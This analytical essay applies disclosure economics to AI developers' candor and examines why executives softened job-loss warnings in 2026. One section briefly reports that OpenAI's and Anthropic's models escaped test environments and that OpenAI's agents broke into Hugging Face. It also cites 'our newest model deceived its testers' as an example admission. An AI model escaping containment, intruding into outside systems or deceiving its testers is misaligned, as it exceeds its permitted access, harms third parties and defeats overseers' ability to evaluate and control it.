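Suppose five companies sell products that look alike but are worth $100, $80, $60, $40 and $20. Each company knows what its own product is worth and can prove it for free. Buyers know only the range. If nobody proves anything, buyers will pay the average, $60, so the company with the $100 product proves its value. The other four products are worth $50 on average, so the company with the $80 product now does better by proving its value too. That lowers the average to $40, so the company with the $60 product does the same. The average is then $30, so the company with the $40 product follows. Buyers can now work out that the last product is worth $20, even though its maker has proved nothing.

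In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of an argument economists call unraveling. In Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, a salesman can withhold facts about his product but can't misstate them, perhaps because the law forbids false advertising. The buyer assumes that anything he withholds is very unfavorable, so his best strategy is to reveal everything. If AI developers were in the same position, the public could treat every gap in a system card as bad news, and developers would have no reason to leave gaps.

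The result requires that disclosure costs nothing, that the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding something, and that the buyer is extremely suspicious. Real people are less suspicious. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), people played a simple game in which one player had private information and chose whether to reveal it to another. The informed players revealed good news and withheld bad news. The others were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback, and the informed players' expectations about them were accurate on average. Voters rarely get such feedback about AI, so someone who assumes that a quiet developer has nothing to hide may not learn for years that she was wrong.

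### What makes silence worthwhile

Unraveling also stops early if speaking is expensive, as Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983. Suppose that proving a product's value costs $25. The company with the $100 product speaks because it keeps $75 instead of $60, and the company with the $80 product speaks because it keeps $55 instead of $50. But the company with the $60 product would keep only $35 by speaking, and it can get $40 by staying quiet with the other two. If proof cost $15, it would speak. Richarson explained in *Discretionary Disclosure* (2001) that the higher the cost, the better the news must be before a company releases it. A hostile public can raise this cost by punishing companies that speak.

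Richardson also described Verrecchia's later result that companies withhold less when their information is more precise, because investors then penalize silence more. A developer with a clear test result should therefore find it harder to stay quiet than one whose researchers have only a hunch about extinction.

Silence can also benefit a company when outsiders don't know whether it has anything to tell. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, used this uncertainty to explain why managers keep quiet even when speaking would not hurt future earnings. Suppose an AI model is equally likely to be safe, and worth $100 million, or dangerous, and worth nothing. There is a 50% chance that its developer knows which. A developer that knew its model was safe would say so, so if the developer says nothing, there is a two-in-three chance that it doesn't know and a one-in-three chance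 that it is hiding bad news. Investors will therefore value the model at about $33 million, which is what a developer with a dangerous model gains by keeping quiet. If there were a 90% chance that the developer knew, that gain would shrink to about $9 million.

Dye's later paper, *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, showed that companies withhold less as investors become more likely to learn whether a company has information. An employee who resigns in protest can have this effect without revealing any test results. After Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and said that senior people there were frightened, the company could hardly claim to have no view on the danger.

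A company may also stay silent because it doesn't know what its audience wants to hear. Philip Bond and Yao Zeng made this argument in *Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018). A politician might hesitate to publish his tax returns because some voters would admire a high income and others would resent it. If he dislikes risk, he will publish them when his income is moderate and stay quiet when it is very high or very low. An AI executive faces a similar problem, since a forecast that AI will replace millions of workers may please investors and infuriate voters. The argument implies that executives with moderate forecasts will speak and those with extreme ones won't, though Amodei's warning that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs is an exception.

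### When activists punish half the truth

Pressure from activists does not always make companies more open. *Greenwash* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2011) models a company with two activities, each of which may turn out well or badly for the environment. The manager may know the results of both, one or neither. He can publish or withhold what he knows, but he can't lie. If he publishes one success and nothing else, an activist investigates. If she finds that he hid a failure, she punishes the company, for example with a boycott. If he publishes nothing, she leaves him alone.

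The difficult case is a manager who knows of one success and one failure. Without the activist, he would publish the success and hide the failure. Once the expected punishment is at least as large as the most he could gain that way, he publishes either both results or neither. Let *r* be the chance that an activity turns out well and θ the chance that the manager knows how it turned out. Investors know both numbers. He publishes both results if

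*r* < 1 / (2 − θ)

and otherwise publishes nothing. If θ is 50%, the cutoff is about 67%. A company with a 40% success rate admits its failure, because investors expected failures anyway and the success is welcome news. A company with an 80% success rate says nothing, because investors already expected the success and the failure would disappoint them. So activists can get more information out of companies with poor reputations while causing those with good ones to "clam up."

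If θ rises to 90%, the cutoff rises to about 91%, and the company with the 80% success rate publishes both results because investors would no longer believe that a silent manager didn't know. Unfortunately, this also gives managers a reason not to find out. Lyon and Maxwell cite research finding that many American firms declined to adopt a standard environmental management system because they wanted to limit public access to what it would record. By publishing system cards, AI developers have made it harder to claim ignorance, at least about dangers they know how to test for. But a developer could still protect itself by not running a test whose result it might have to explain.

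Some evidence fits the more hopeful half of the model. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska in 1989, major oil companies on average doubled the space they gave to the environment in their annual reports. Exxon had little choice, but its competitors also wrote more. Lyon and Maxwell attribute this to greater scrutiny of the whole industry. But more pages are weak evidence of candor, because a company can fill them with reassurance.

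Lyon and Maxwell say that their analysis applies wherever people might call an incomplete account hypocritical. That makes it most relevant to developers that present themselves as responsible. Anthropic, for example, praised its safeguards just after its employee Evan Hubinger had admitted that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. In the model, this corresponds to publicizing a success after an employee has revealed a failure. But the activist in the model punishes only concealment. Many opponents of AI object to the danger itself, so they might punish a developer even if it published both its successes and its failures. This makes silence more attractive than it is in the model.

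### Companies that keep quiet about good news

The best evidence that scrutiny can silence companies comes from climate policy, where "greenhushing" means deliberately saying little about one's environmental goals or achievements. Trellis' *Why 2025 was the Year of Greenhushing* (2025) describes a large American company that refused to let a journalist write about its electric vehicles. "Trump hates EVs," an employee explained. "We don't want a target on our backs."

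Trellis also reported a survey of 75 firms, in which 85% had maintained or expanded their sustainability programs but only 16% had publicly reaffirmed them. Fewer companies have probably gone quiet than this gap suggests, since a company can keep talking about a program without formally reaffirming it. Fast Company Middle East covered a larger and more direct survey of 400 executives at American companies with revenue over $1 billion, in which 87% said they had kept or raised their spending on sustainability and 31% said they were talking about it less. EcoVadis, which ran that survey, sells sustainability ratings, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

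Greener companies may be especially likely to go quiet, as Lyon and Maxwell's model implies. In an anonymous survey that Grist reported, 88% of environmental services companies said they were cutting back their messages about climate targets, compared with 72% of oil and gas companies. Yet 93% of the environmental services companies said they were on track to meet their targets.

These surveys rely on what executives say about themselves. Carlos and Lewis (2017), in *Strategic Silence*, avoided that problem by studying an honor that anyone could verify, membership in the Dow Jones Sustainability Index. They searched members' reports and press releases from 1999 to 2014 for any mention of it, as they explained in LSE Business Review's *Strategic silence*. They concluded that some companies kept quiet because they feared accusations of hypocrisy. The method would also suit AI. Researchers could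 find out independently what a developer knows or does, then check whether it told anyone.

*Greenhushing and Reputational Threat* (2026) covers 1,512 companies from 2003 to 2022. Companies reported more as they did more for the environment, up to a point, after which they reported less. Those with strong reputations reached that point at a lower level of activity. The paper's model gives one reason. Suppose a well-run company has an 80% chance of satisfying its critics when they investigate it, and a badly run one has a 40% chance. If investors think a well-run company has only a 30% chance of being well run, an investigation will raise their estimate by about nine percentage points on average. If they already think the chance is 90%, the average gain is less than one point, which may not justify attracting attention. The pattern in the data fits this explanation but can't establish why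 any particular company reported less.

In 2025, according to Trellis, Republican attorneys general went after companies and nonprofits for their climate efforts, while environmental groups and class action lawyers sued companies for overstating theirs. A German court ruled that Apple's advertisements calling a watch "CO2 neutral" were misleading. As in Bond and Zeng's argument, almost anything a company said could anger someone. Trellis (2026) reported that the share of consumers who saw at least some sustainability messages from brands fell from 49% to 36% in a year.

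Saying less doesn't always mean being less candid, though. IHRB's *'Green hush' risks just transition momentum when it's needed most* (2025) suggests that some companies are sensibly abandoning unrealistic pledges. Likewise, an AI executive who stops making overconfident forecasts might be getting more honest.

Greenhushing companies keep quiet about climate programs that would normally win them some praise, because their fear of attack outweighs it. An AI developer would be hiding bad news, and it can expect less praise for admitting a danger, so it has more reason to stay silent. But it would also be in much more trouble than a greenhushing company if somebody found out what it had hidden.

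### A worked example

The following figures are invented to illustrate the choice. Suppose a developer would lose an amount *k* by admitting a risk. If it stays silent, there is a probability *q* that the risk comes out anyway, and then it loses a larger amount, *L*. The expected cost of silence is *q* times *L*, so silence is cheaper when

*k* > *q* × *L*

Suppose candor costs a developer $100 million (*k*) and silence costs it $1 billion (*L*) if exposed. If the chance of exposure is 5%, silence has an expected cost of $50 million, so the developer keeps quiet. At 15%, the expected cost of silence is $150 million, and candor is cheaper. The expected costs are equal at 10%.

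A more hostile public can raise all three quantities, because customers punish an admission more severely (*k*), more people look for secrets (*q*), and a cover-up causes more outrage (*L*).

| Situation | *k* | *q* | *L* | Expected cost of silence | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $100 million | 5% | $1 billion | $50 million | Silence |
| All three double | $200 million | 10% | $2 billion | $200 million | Equal |
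| All three triple | $300 million | 15% | $3 billion | $450 million | Candor |
| *k* rises fivefold, the others double | $500 million | 10% | $2 billion | $200 million | Silence |

Raising *k*, *q* and *L* by the same factor favors candor, because the penalty for silence is the product *qL*. If all three double, the penalty for candor doubles but the penalty for silence quadruples. Hostility makes silence more attractive only if it raises *k* by a larger factor than it raises *qL*. That could easily happen if people mainly punish companies for admitting dangers and seldom discover the ones they hide.

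The cost of silence is limited because the chance of exposure can't exceed 100% and a company can't lose more than it is worth. Beyond a certain point, *L* is the same whether the hidden danger could kill a thousand people or everyone, so the comparison gives a developer too little reason to reveal the worst risks. Attitudes to risk also matter. A cautious executive might accept a guaranteed loss of $100 million to avoid a small chance of losing $1 billion, while one who expects to retire before anyone finds out might ignore *L* altogether.

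### What moves each quantity for an AI developer

Investors can punish an admission by selling their shares or refusing to fund the next model. Rivals can use it to win over worried customers, and lawmakers can cite it in support of a ban. But *k* includes only losses that depend on what the developer says. A town council facing voters who are angry about data centers, for example, may refuse a permit whether or not the developer admits anything. Hostility can even lower *k*. If people already expect the worst of a company, as with the company with a poor record in Lyon and Maxwell's model, a confession may not make them think much less of it.

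Employees probably have the largest effect on *q*. Hundreds of them may know about a danger, and Coxon's resignation showed how quickly one of them can reach the public. Public anger and whistleblower protection laws may encourage others to speak. The outside evaluators that Amodei proposed would also make secrets harder to keep. So would a rival that publishes the same flaw in its own model, because people would then ask whether the silent company had found it too. A developer can lower *q* by telling fewer employees about a problem, in which case public hostility would leave even its own staff less informed.

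*L* depends on how badly people react to the concealment as well as to the danger. Juries, regulators and customers may forgive a company for a flaw it reported but not for one it hid. No one has measured these quantities for an AI developer, so we can't use the comparison to predict what OpenAI or Anthropic will do. But when a developer's behavior changes, it suggests possible causes to look for, such as a resignation that made exposure more likely or a new investor who would punish bad news.

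### Warnings about AI and admissions about one's own model

"AI could cause human extinction" and "our newest model deceived its testers" are both alarming statements, but the first costs a developer much less. Suppose a general warning costs the industry $400 million in sales, spread in proportion to market share. A developer with a quarter of the market loses $100 million, and its rivals lose the rest. If the developer instead admits a serious flaw in its own model and customers withdraw $400 million of business, it bears the whole loss, and its rivals may gain some of those customers.

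A general warning may also help sell the product or win rules that bind every company. It is hard to disprove because it usually concerns the distant future and rarely comes with a test outsiders could repeat. But an admission about a particular model gives customers a reason to leave now and lawyers something specific to quote.

An executive who often warns about extinction may still be secretive about the company's own products, so counting warnings would make the company look more candid than it is. If public hostility makes it more damaging to admit problems, a developer could issue more warnings about AI in general while revealing less about its own models.

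Developers sometimes make damaging admissions, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in the summer of 2026 after their models escaped from test environments. But the escapes affected people outside the companies. Hugging Face, for example, had its own reasons to investigate after OpenAI's agents broke into it. Because the incidents were likely to be exposed, disclosure, though honest, may also have hurt the companies less than silence would have. A developer would give better evidence of candor by publishing a flaw that nobody else could have found.

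### What the comparison leaves out

Some people tell the truth even when they will lose money by it. Coxon, for example, gave up his Anthropic shares by resigning when he did. An executive with similar convictions might admit a danger even when *k* is far larger than *q* times *L*. If he also thinks AI could kill him and his family, the company's losses are a small part of what he stands to lose.

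Other executives may never consciously choose between silence and candor. Someone whose fortune depends on AI has a strong motive to believe it is safe, and may come to believe it sincerely. He would then be mistaken about the risk rather than knowingly understating it. Self-deception leaves no incriminating messages for a court to find, so from outside it can look just like honest optimism. Raising the penalty for concealment would do little to change what he says, since he doesn't think he has anything to conceal.

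The comparison also treats a company as one person, but a safety researcher, a head of sales and a lawyer may disagree about how dangerous a model is, and each has different things to lose by speaking. The researcher may worry most about her reputation among other scientists, and the lawyer about lawsuits. Hubinger's admission and Anthropic's praise of its own safeguards may each have been made without a company-wide decision about what to reveal.

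## Why did AI executives soften their warnings about jobs?

In the spring of 2026, several executives who had predicted that AI would destroy many jobs began to sound much more hopeful. The shift came about a year after the starkest prediction and within weeks of the attack on Sam Altman's house, while OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public. It looks like a response to backlash, but Dario Amodei soon returned to his warnings, and the executives also had honest reasons to lower their forecasts.

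### The original warnings

Along with his warning about half of entry-level white-collar jobs, Amodei told Axios in May 2025 that unemployment could reach 10% to 20% within one to five years, and he urged companies and politicians to stop "sugarcoating" the risk (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar*). US unemployment was only 4.2% in June 2026. In a January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei called AI a "general labor substitute for humans" and warned that it might create a lasting underclass of people with no work or very low pay.

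Altman had been nearly as blunt. In 2025 he warned that whole categories of jobs would disappear, as Hoover recalled in *Tech execs are hoping you forget all that 'AI is going to* (2026). That October he said he would be ashamed if OpenAI were not the first large company with an AI chief executive, according to *奥特曼承认：高估了AI抢饭碗！黄仁勋：失业论完全搞反了* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元.

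### OpenAI asks for calmer talk

On the afternoon of April 10, hours after the attack, Altman published a post under a photo of his husband and baby. He wrote that "the fear and anxiety about AI is justified" and that "we should de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics." He didn't withdraw any forecasts. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* described the call to de-escalate as odd, since Altman and his fellow chief executives had spent a decade telling people to be alarmed. The column's writer is engaged to an Anthropic employee.

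A week later Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, complained that some of the talk about AI was "not necessarily responsible." He also gave a factual reason for toning it down, saying that people had made extreme predictions that "haven't come to fruition," according to Angelo. He distanced himself from both "doomers" and optimists who promise everyone a beach house.

### Amodei and the Jevons paradox

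On May 5, Amodei appeared with Jamie Dimon, head of the bank JPMorgan Chase, at an Anthropic briefing on financial services in New York. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, reported that he now offered a much more comforting theory. Amodei said that if 90% of a job is automated, everyone does the other 10%, which "kind of expands to be 100% of what people do" and makes them about ten times as productive.

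He was drawing on the Jevons paradox. The 19th-century British economist William Stanley Jevons noticed that when steam engines began to use coal more efficiently, total coal consumption went up, because people found many more uses for the cheaper power. Similarly, if AI makes legal work cheaper, people may buy so much more of it that lawyers stay busy.

Amodei also mentioned Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science that the slowest part of a system limits its overall speed. It explains where "ten times" comes from. If AI instantly does a share *p* of the work, a person can finish

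1 / (1 − *p*)

times as much as before, which is 10 when *p* is 90%. Suppose 100 lawyers review 1,000 contracts a week. With AI doing 90% of the work, they could review 10,000. All of them keep their jobs only if clients want ten times as many contracts reviewed at the new price. If clients want 4,000, the firm needs 40 lawyers. And if AI improves until it does 99% of the work, demand has to grow a hundredfold, so the theory becomes less comforting as AI gets better.

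It also assumes that customers and workers have time to adjust. Amodei conceded this almost immediately, saying that AI "is moving faster than all these previous technologies" and might cause a "big disruption." Some coverage misreported his argument, including an AFP story on CTV News that had him predicting humans would do the remaining 10% if AI automated 90% of jobs. He had been talking about 90% of the work within a job.

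### Altman retracts and Amodei warns again

Altman went much further on May 26, at a Commonwealth Bank of Australia conference in Sydney. He had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level white-collar jobs by then, and said, "I'm delighted to be wrong about this," according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse*. Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Altman Says AI Unlikely to Lead to 'Jobs Apocalypse'* (2026) reports that he also said the rapid development of AI would not lead to a global jobs apocalypse.

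The day before, Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, had called it "just too lazy" for chief executives to blame AI for layoffs. "I think we're scaring people and that's irresponsible," he said. CTV News counted him among the people stepping back from dire predictions, but noted that he had long argued AI would create as many jobs as it displaced. He was also talking about layoffs from two years earlier, which he said AI couldn't have caused because it had become useful only in the last six months. If that is right, the lack of job losses so far is weak evidence about the next five years.

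Anthropic, however, kept warning about job losses. That same week, its cofounder Chris Olah told a conference at the Vatican that AI might well "displace human labor at very large scale." In June, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that there was a "decent possibility" of "significant enduring job loss" despite everyone's efforts, and that this might be "an intrinsic property of the technology." He denied trying to be a "prophet of doom" and said he had warned people so that governments and companies could prepare.

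In July, Anthropic's own head of economics, Peter McCrory, published an analysis closer to Altman's view. Lichtenberg reported that McCrory did not "see significant impact of AI on the U.S. labor market." Unemployment had not risen more among workers whose tasks people often automate with Claude than among other workers. He didn't expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year.

Amodei and McCrory could both be right, although the press treated McCrory's view as a contradiction of Amodei's. Amodei's forecast of one to five years runs until May 2030, while McCrory's expectation covered only the period to July 2027. McCrory also accepted that hiring had weakened for the people Amodei had warned about, young workers in the jobs most exposed to AI.

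### What they said in the autumn

Altman stayed optimistic. By July he had abandoned the idea of an AI chief executive, saying on a podcast that people want to know who makes a company's decisions and whom to hold responsible. In October, *I think this is a great time to go do the new* (Moore, 2026) reported that he advised young people starting work to throw out the rulebook and try something new.

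Anthropic kept publishing bleak possibilities. In September it outlined three levels of disruption to the US job market, one of which Jassem (2026) used in the headline *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs in four*. That could be a larger loss than the "half" Amodei had predicted, because his figure covered only entry-level jobs. If fewer than 40% of white-collar jobs are entry-level, a fifth of all white-collar jobs is more than half of the entry-level ones. However, Anthropic was describing a scenario, not making a prediction as Amodei had.

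Anthropic's shares began trading in November. On November 25, *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years* (Puri, 2026) reported a warning from Amodei about entry-level office workers, but the warning is so similar to his from 2025 that the article may be retelling old remarks. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says Employment Risks May Shape U.S. AI Deployment Pace*, from early December, is better evidence that he was still talking about the risk to jobs after the listing. He said this risk might limit how fast the United States deploys AI, though he opposed a pause by the American industry alone.

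### What replaced the warnings

OpenAI replaced warnings with promises of benefit, as Lehane had recommended. Denise Dresser, the company's chief revenue officer, had told staff in an April memo that "our positive message will win over time." Altman told CNBC in early June that the industry had underestimated how far it could "keep people at the center of everything."

Amodei argued that people worry about AI because they correctly see that the risks are real, and that an advertising campaign would not change that. He wrote that it had become popular in the industry to treat public hostility as a PR problem that called for "better marketing," a view he rejected "completely."

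Amodei's company instead published an *Economic Policy Framework* (Anthropic, 2026), which organized its proposals by how bad unemployment gets. At around 5%, it recommended measures such as wage insurance. If a woman lost a $70,000 job to AI and found another that paid $50,000, the government would temporarily cover part of the difference. Anthropic admitted that the evidence for wage insurance was encouraging in the United States but less so in Canada and Germany. It also proposed investment accounts for every American, funded partly with shares in AI companies, so that people would have a stake in the technology that replaces them. At around 10% unemployment, it wanted longer unemployment benefits and said it would support rules limiting how fast companies displace workers. Amodei wrote that if AI permanently reduced the demand for labor, many people might need a basic income, perhaps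 paid for by taxes on the companies responsible.

In May 2025, 10% unemployment was the low end of what Amodei thought could happen within five years. A year later, he used 10% as the level at which certain policies would begin. This change doesn't show whether he had lowered his estimate. "Decent possibility" could mean 15% or 50%, and neither he nor Altman replaced the old numbers with new ones.

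### Five explanations

Each of the likely causes should have left a different pattern in who softened, when, and in front of whom.

| Explanation | When warnings should soften | Audience | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public hostility | Soon after an attack or a rise in anger | Voters and the press, much less in private | Mostly the people and companies under attack |
| Share listings | In the months before a listing | Investors | OpenAI and Anthropic, but not companies already listed |
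| Labor data | After figures show little displacement | Everyone | Anyone who follows the figures |
| Sincere revision | When the speaker finds a good reason, and then lastingly | Everyone, including staff in private | Depends on the person |
| Competition | When companies fight over the same customers | Business customers | Rivals should sound different from each other |

The explanations overlap. Calm labor data could sincerely change an executive's mind, for example, or merely give him a respectable excuse.

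### Did hostility do it?

Hostility explains OpenAI's behavior better than Anthropic's. Within a week of the attack on Altman's house, both he and Lehane asked for calmer talk. But Altman didn't withdraw his forecast until more than six weeks later, in front of bankers in Australia. The general public mood explains the change less well than the attack does, since the share of Americans who told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI had barely changed since 2023.

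Amodei responded to hostility by talking more about jobs. He wrote in June that anger at data centers was largely an outlet for economic anxiety, and that the industry needed to offer people real solutions. He thought the backlash had made politicians unusually willing to act, and he called public concern "democratic accountability working as it should." Anthropic already wanted regulation, so it had much more reason to welcome public anger than a company that opposes new rules.

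### Did the share listings do it?

Axios' *AI evangelists chill out on worker-bloodbath rhetoric* noted that the softer talk came just before the expected listings of OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic submitted a confidential draft of its filing on June 1, less than four weeks after Amodei's appearance with Dimon.

Pleasing investors doesn't seem to explain why Amodei softened his warnings, because he didn't stay soft until they had bought the shares. He published his essay about enduring job loss within ten days of the filing, and Anthropic published its three levels of disruption in September. In August, Gizmodo's *Anthropic Is Reportedly Being Upfront With Would-Be Investors About AI Backlash* relayed a CNBC report that the prospectus would describe the public's fear and anger. *Amodei Video Games for AI Job Losses* (Thakker, 2026) reports that the shares were eventually priced at $83.

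*AI Leaders Move Away From Job Loss Narrative* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that in June Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, also walked back his prediction about white-collar work. An upcoming listing can't have been his reason, because Microsoft's shares have traded publicly for decades, though the company still has shareholders to reassure.

Investors may not prefer softer warnings, either. Hoover argued that the frightening predictions had helped justify valuations of nearly a trillion dollars and sell subscriptions to businesses. Investors who want AI to replace workers might be disappointed to hear that it won't. The listings could still have influenced OpenAI, whose tone stayed soft, but they explain little about Anthropic.

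### Did the labor data do it?

By May 2026, executives could point to many reassuring figures. Axios cited Stanford researchers who found that unemployment had risen since 2023 mostly in the sectors least exposed to AI. Openings for software engineers on the job site Indeed were up 18% in a year, while openings overall were down 4.3%. *奥特曼认错、阿莫迪改口* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, described a study by Ramp and Revelio Labs of nearly 22,000 American companies. The companies that spent the most on AI, over $30 per employee a month, had grown their workforce by 10.2%. However, fast-growing companies can also afford more AI, so the spending may not have caused the hiring.

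The same article cited a less optimistic estimate from Goldman Sachs, that AI had eliminated a net 16,000 jobs a month over the past year, with young and entry-level workers affected most. That is still far slower than Amodei forecast. At that rate, AI would take roughly 50 years to raise unemployment from 4.2% to 10% in a US labor force of about 170 million, even if nobody who lost a job found another. Amodei was, however, predicting that the rate would increase.

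Chief executives' survey answers changed too. EY (2026) reported that the share who expected AI investment to reduce their headcount fell from 46% in January 2025 to 24% in December. In May 2026, EY announced that the figure had fallen to 20%, but this is harder to compare with the earlier figures because it came from a different question. In EY's *Can disciplined ambition unlock growth in a volatile global economy?* (2026), chief executives could choose up to two ways in which AI would change their workforce strategy over three years, and 20% chose "reducing hiring in certain roles." That would leave out anyone who planned to hire less but thought two other changes were more important.

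Other surveys gave mixed results. *More CEOs envision hiring than firing due to AI, CEO survey finds* (Axios, 2026) reports that only 9% of the heads of large American companies told KPMG they would cut jobs because of AI in 2026, while 55% expected to hire more. But *More Companies Looking To Slash Junior Roles in Shift Driven by AI* (VCPost, 2026) reports that nearly 43% of 415 chief executives surveyed by the Oliver Wyman Forum and the New York Stock Exchange planned to reduce their focus on junior roles within two years. A company can hire more people overall while taking on fewer beginners. If many companies did this, total employment would look healthy while graduates struggled to find work.

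The main problem with the labor data as an explanation is timing. Most of the fall in EY's figures had happened by December 2025, yet Amodei published one of his darkest essays in January. The figures didn't change suddenly in May. OpenAI and Anthropic also had the same data, so the data alone can't explain why the two companies took such different positions.

### Did they change their minds?

Altman behaved in some ways as if he had really changed his mind about jobs. He admitted a specific error, saying that his "intuitions were just off." The Wall Street Journal's *Big Tech Has Suddenly Flipped on the AI Jobs Wipeout Scenario* (2026) quotes him saying that OpenAI had been roughly right about the technology but "pretty wrong on the social and economic implications." He repeated the new view for months, and he had a reason for it from his own experience. He had tried letting an AI answer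 his messages under the signature "Sam's AI" but went back to answering them himself because people cared about dealing with a human.

But he gave up nothing by saying this, since bankers, television viewers and listeners to an investment podcast all had reasons to like the new message. It would be more convincing if he repeated it where it hurt OpenAI, perhaps by telling a customer not to expect savings from layoffs.

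Amodei probably didn't change his mind much. His June essay refers readers back to *The Adolescence of Technology* for the argument that AI may move too fast for the Jevons paradox to protect workers, so he already knew about the theory in January and doubted that it would be enough. In May, speaking to journalists alongside the head of a bank, he presented the theory sympathetically and included his doubt as a caveat. In June he made the doubt central again. He changed his emphasis to suit the occasion, but he didn't understate the danger, because he told both audiences about it.

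### Did competition do it?

Competition best explains why the two companies diverged, since optimism makes OpenAI easier to distinguish from Anthropic. In her April memo, Dresser told OpenAI's staff that Anthropic had built its story on fear, restriction, and the belief that a few elites should be in charge of AI. At the time, OpenAI was turning toward business customers, a market where Anthropic was catching up. In Sydney, Altman attributed talk of a jobs apocalypse to "some of the companies in our space."

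Business customers also had less use for the old message by then. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) described a Bain survey of nearly 1,000 companies that summed up their experience of investing in AI as "the value didn't arrive." Uber's chief operating officer said AI costs were becoming "harder to justify." If companies aren't saving much money by replacing people, a developer may do better by promising to make the existing staff more productive. Amodei made a similar point at the New York briefing when he said companies could do the same with fewer resources, which leads to layoffs, or do more with the same resources.

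The memo is a single message from the person in charge of sales. It shows that a senior executive saw optimism as a commercial advantage six weeks before Altman's retraction, but not that Altman chose his words for that reason or still believed the old forecast. Competition is also a poor explanation for what Suleyman and Huang said, since neither of their companies was in OpenAI's position.

### Damage control or an overdue correction?

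Skeptics think the executives were doing damage control, saying what was useful at the time. As Tech Brew reported, an MIT economics professor told *The Wall Street Journal* that it is "simply bad business to say that your great new product will destroy the economy." Tech Brew called the timing convenient and noted that large layoffs were continuing, with almost 5,000 at Microsoft in July and about 8,000 at Meta in May. The professor's remark is plausible, but it was just as true in 2025, when the same executives were making dire predictions. It can explain the shift only in combination with something that had changed, such as the attack, the disappointed customers or the approaching sale of shares.

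The kinder reading is that the original forecasts were poor and the executives corrected them late. Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer who never shared the pessimism, called the warnings "extremely destructive" in May and said they were making high school students depressed (Angelo, 2026, *An AI ‘godfather’ says CEOs hyping job loss are ‘extremely destructive’*). If the forecasts had little evidence behind them, dropping them left the public better informed, whatever the motive. This reading fits Altman's admission that he had expected more job losses by now. It is less convincing for Amodei's forecast, which had four years left to run and concerned models far more capable than those of 2025.

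Both explanations can be true of the same person. An executive might realize in January that his forecast was too high but say so only in May, when it suited him. He might also have exaggerated in 2025 to impress investors, in which case the softer message was closer to what he believed. The softer message is an understatement only if he still privately expected the harsher outcome.

Internal documents could settle much of this question. Altman's optimism would look dishonest if OpenAI's financial plans from May 2026 assumed that customers would soon replace large numbers of workers, and sincere if its economists had lowered their estimates of job losses over the winter. Sales presentations would also help, because a company that promises its customers smaller payrolls while promising the public that jobs are safe is misleading at least one of them. Drafts of speeches would be useful too,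 especially if they include comments from the communications staff about polls or the share sale.

Thakker relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that Amodei, while still at OpenAI, had suggested in a Slack chat that immersive video games might ease the political unrest caused by AI joblessness. The idea is embarrassing, but the message is mild evidence of his sincerity. Years before he had Claude to sell, he was apparently already worried in private about the danger he later described in public.

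Another test is what executives say later. If unemployment rises among young office workers, an executive who lowered his forecast because of the data should raise it again, even during a share sale. This would be easier to check if his forecast included a number.

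## Have developers also softened their warnings about catastrophe?

OpenAI's warnings about catastrophe grew stronger as its warnings about jobs faded, which suggests that public hostility hasn't made AI companies quieter about every danger. Sam Altman withdrew his forecast of job losses in May 2026, but by September he was arguing that the whole industry should develop AI more slowly for safety. Anthropic's warnings about catastrophe also grew stronger during the year. Of the large developers, only Meta openly resisted.

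### Warnings that came before the products

Some of these executives were worried about AI long before they had much of it to sell. Elon Musk said in 2014 that "we are summoning the demon." A year later, in a blog post that Platformer quoted, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity." He added that "we may go away" if humans stopped being the fittest species. He helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit that December. Dario Amodei was working on the risks of AI by 2016, about five years before he cofounded Anthropic.

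After ChatGPT came out, politicians began asking about these fears. On May 16, 2023, Altman told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that his worst fear was that the industry would cause "significant harm to the world." He recommended a new agency that would license the most capable models and could revoke those licenses. Two weeks later he signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, which placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also signed, so the heads of three leading laboratories had now publicly agreed that AI might end humanity. But the statement gave no probability and didn't commit them to do anything.

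### OpenAI retreats, then returns

Altman sounded very different when he testified to the Senate Commerce Committee on May 8, 2025. He said it would be "disastrous" for America's lead in AI if companies needed government approval before releasing a model. Two years earlier he had recommended something close to such a requirement. He didn't say extinction had become less likely, and someone can fear a technology and still oppose licensing it. But the senators heard much more about beating China than about the dangers of AI.

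Public anger is a poor explanation for this change, because Pew's measure of concern about AI had hardly moved since the summer of 2023. Politics in Washington had changed much more. Republicans now controlled the Senate and the White House, and they wanted fewer rules. Altman also still used alarming language elsewhere. On a podcast in 2025, he compared the effort to build superhuman AI to the Manhattan Project and imagined scientists looking at their creation and asking, "what have we done?"

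OpenAI's lobbying was closer to the second testimony than to the first. According to Platformer, the company opposed a California safety bill, SB 1047, and pressed the European Union to weaken its AI Act. It also backed an Illinois bill that would protect developers from liability for serious harm, as long as they published safety reports and hadn't caused the harm recklessly or on purpose. Altman made his appeal for calmer rhetoric later, in April 2026.

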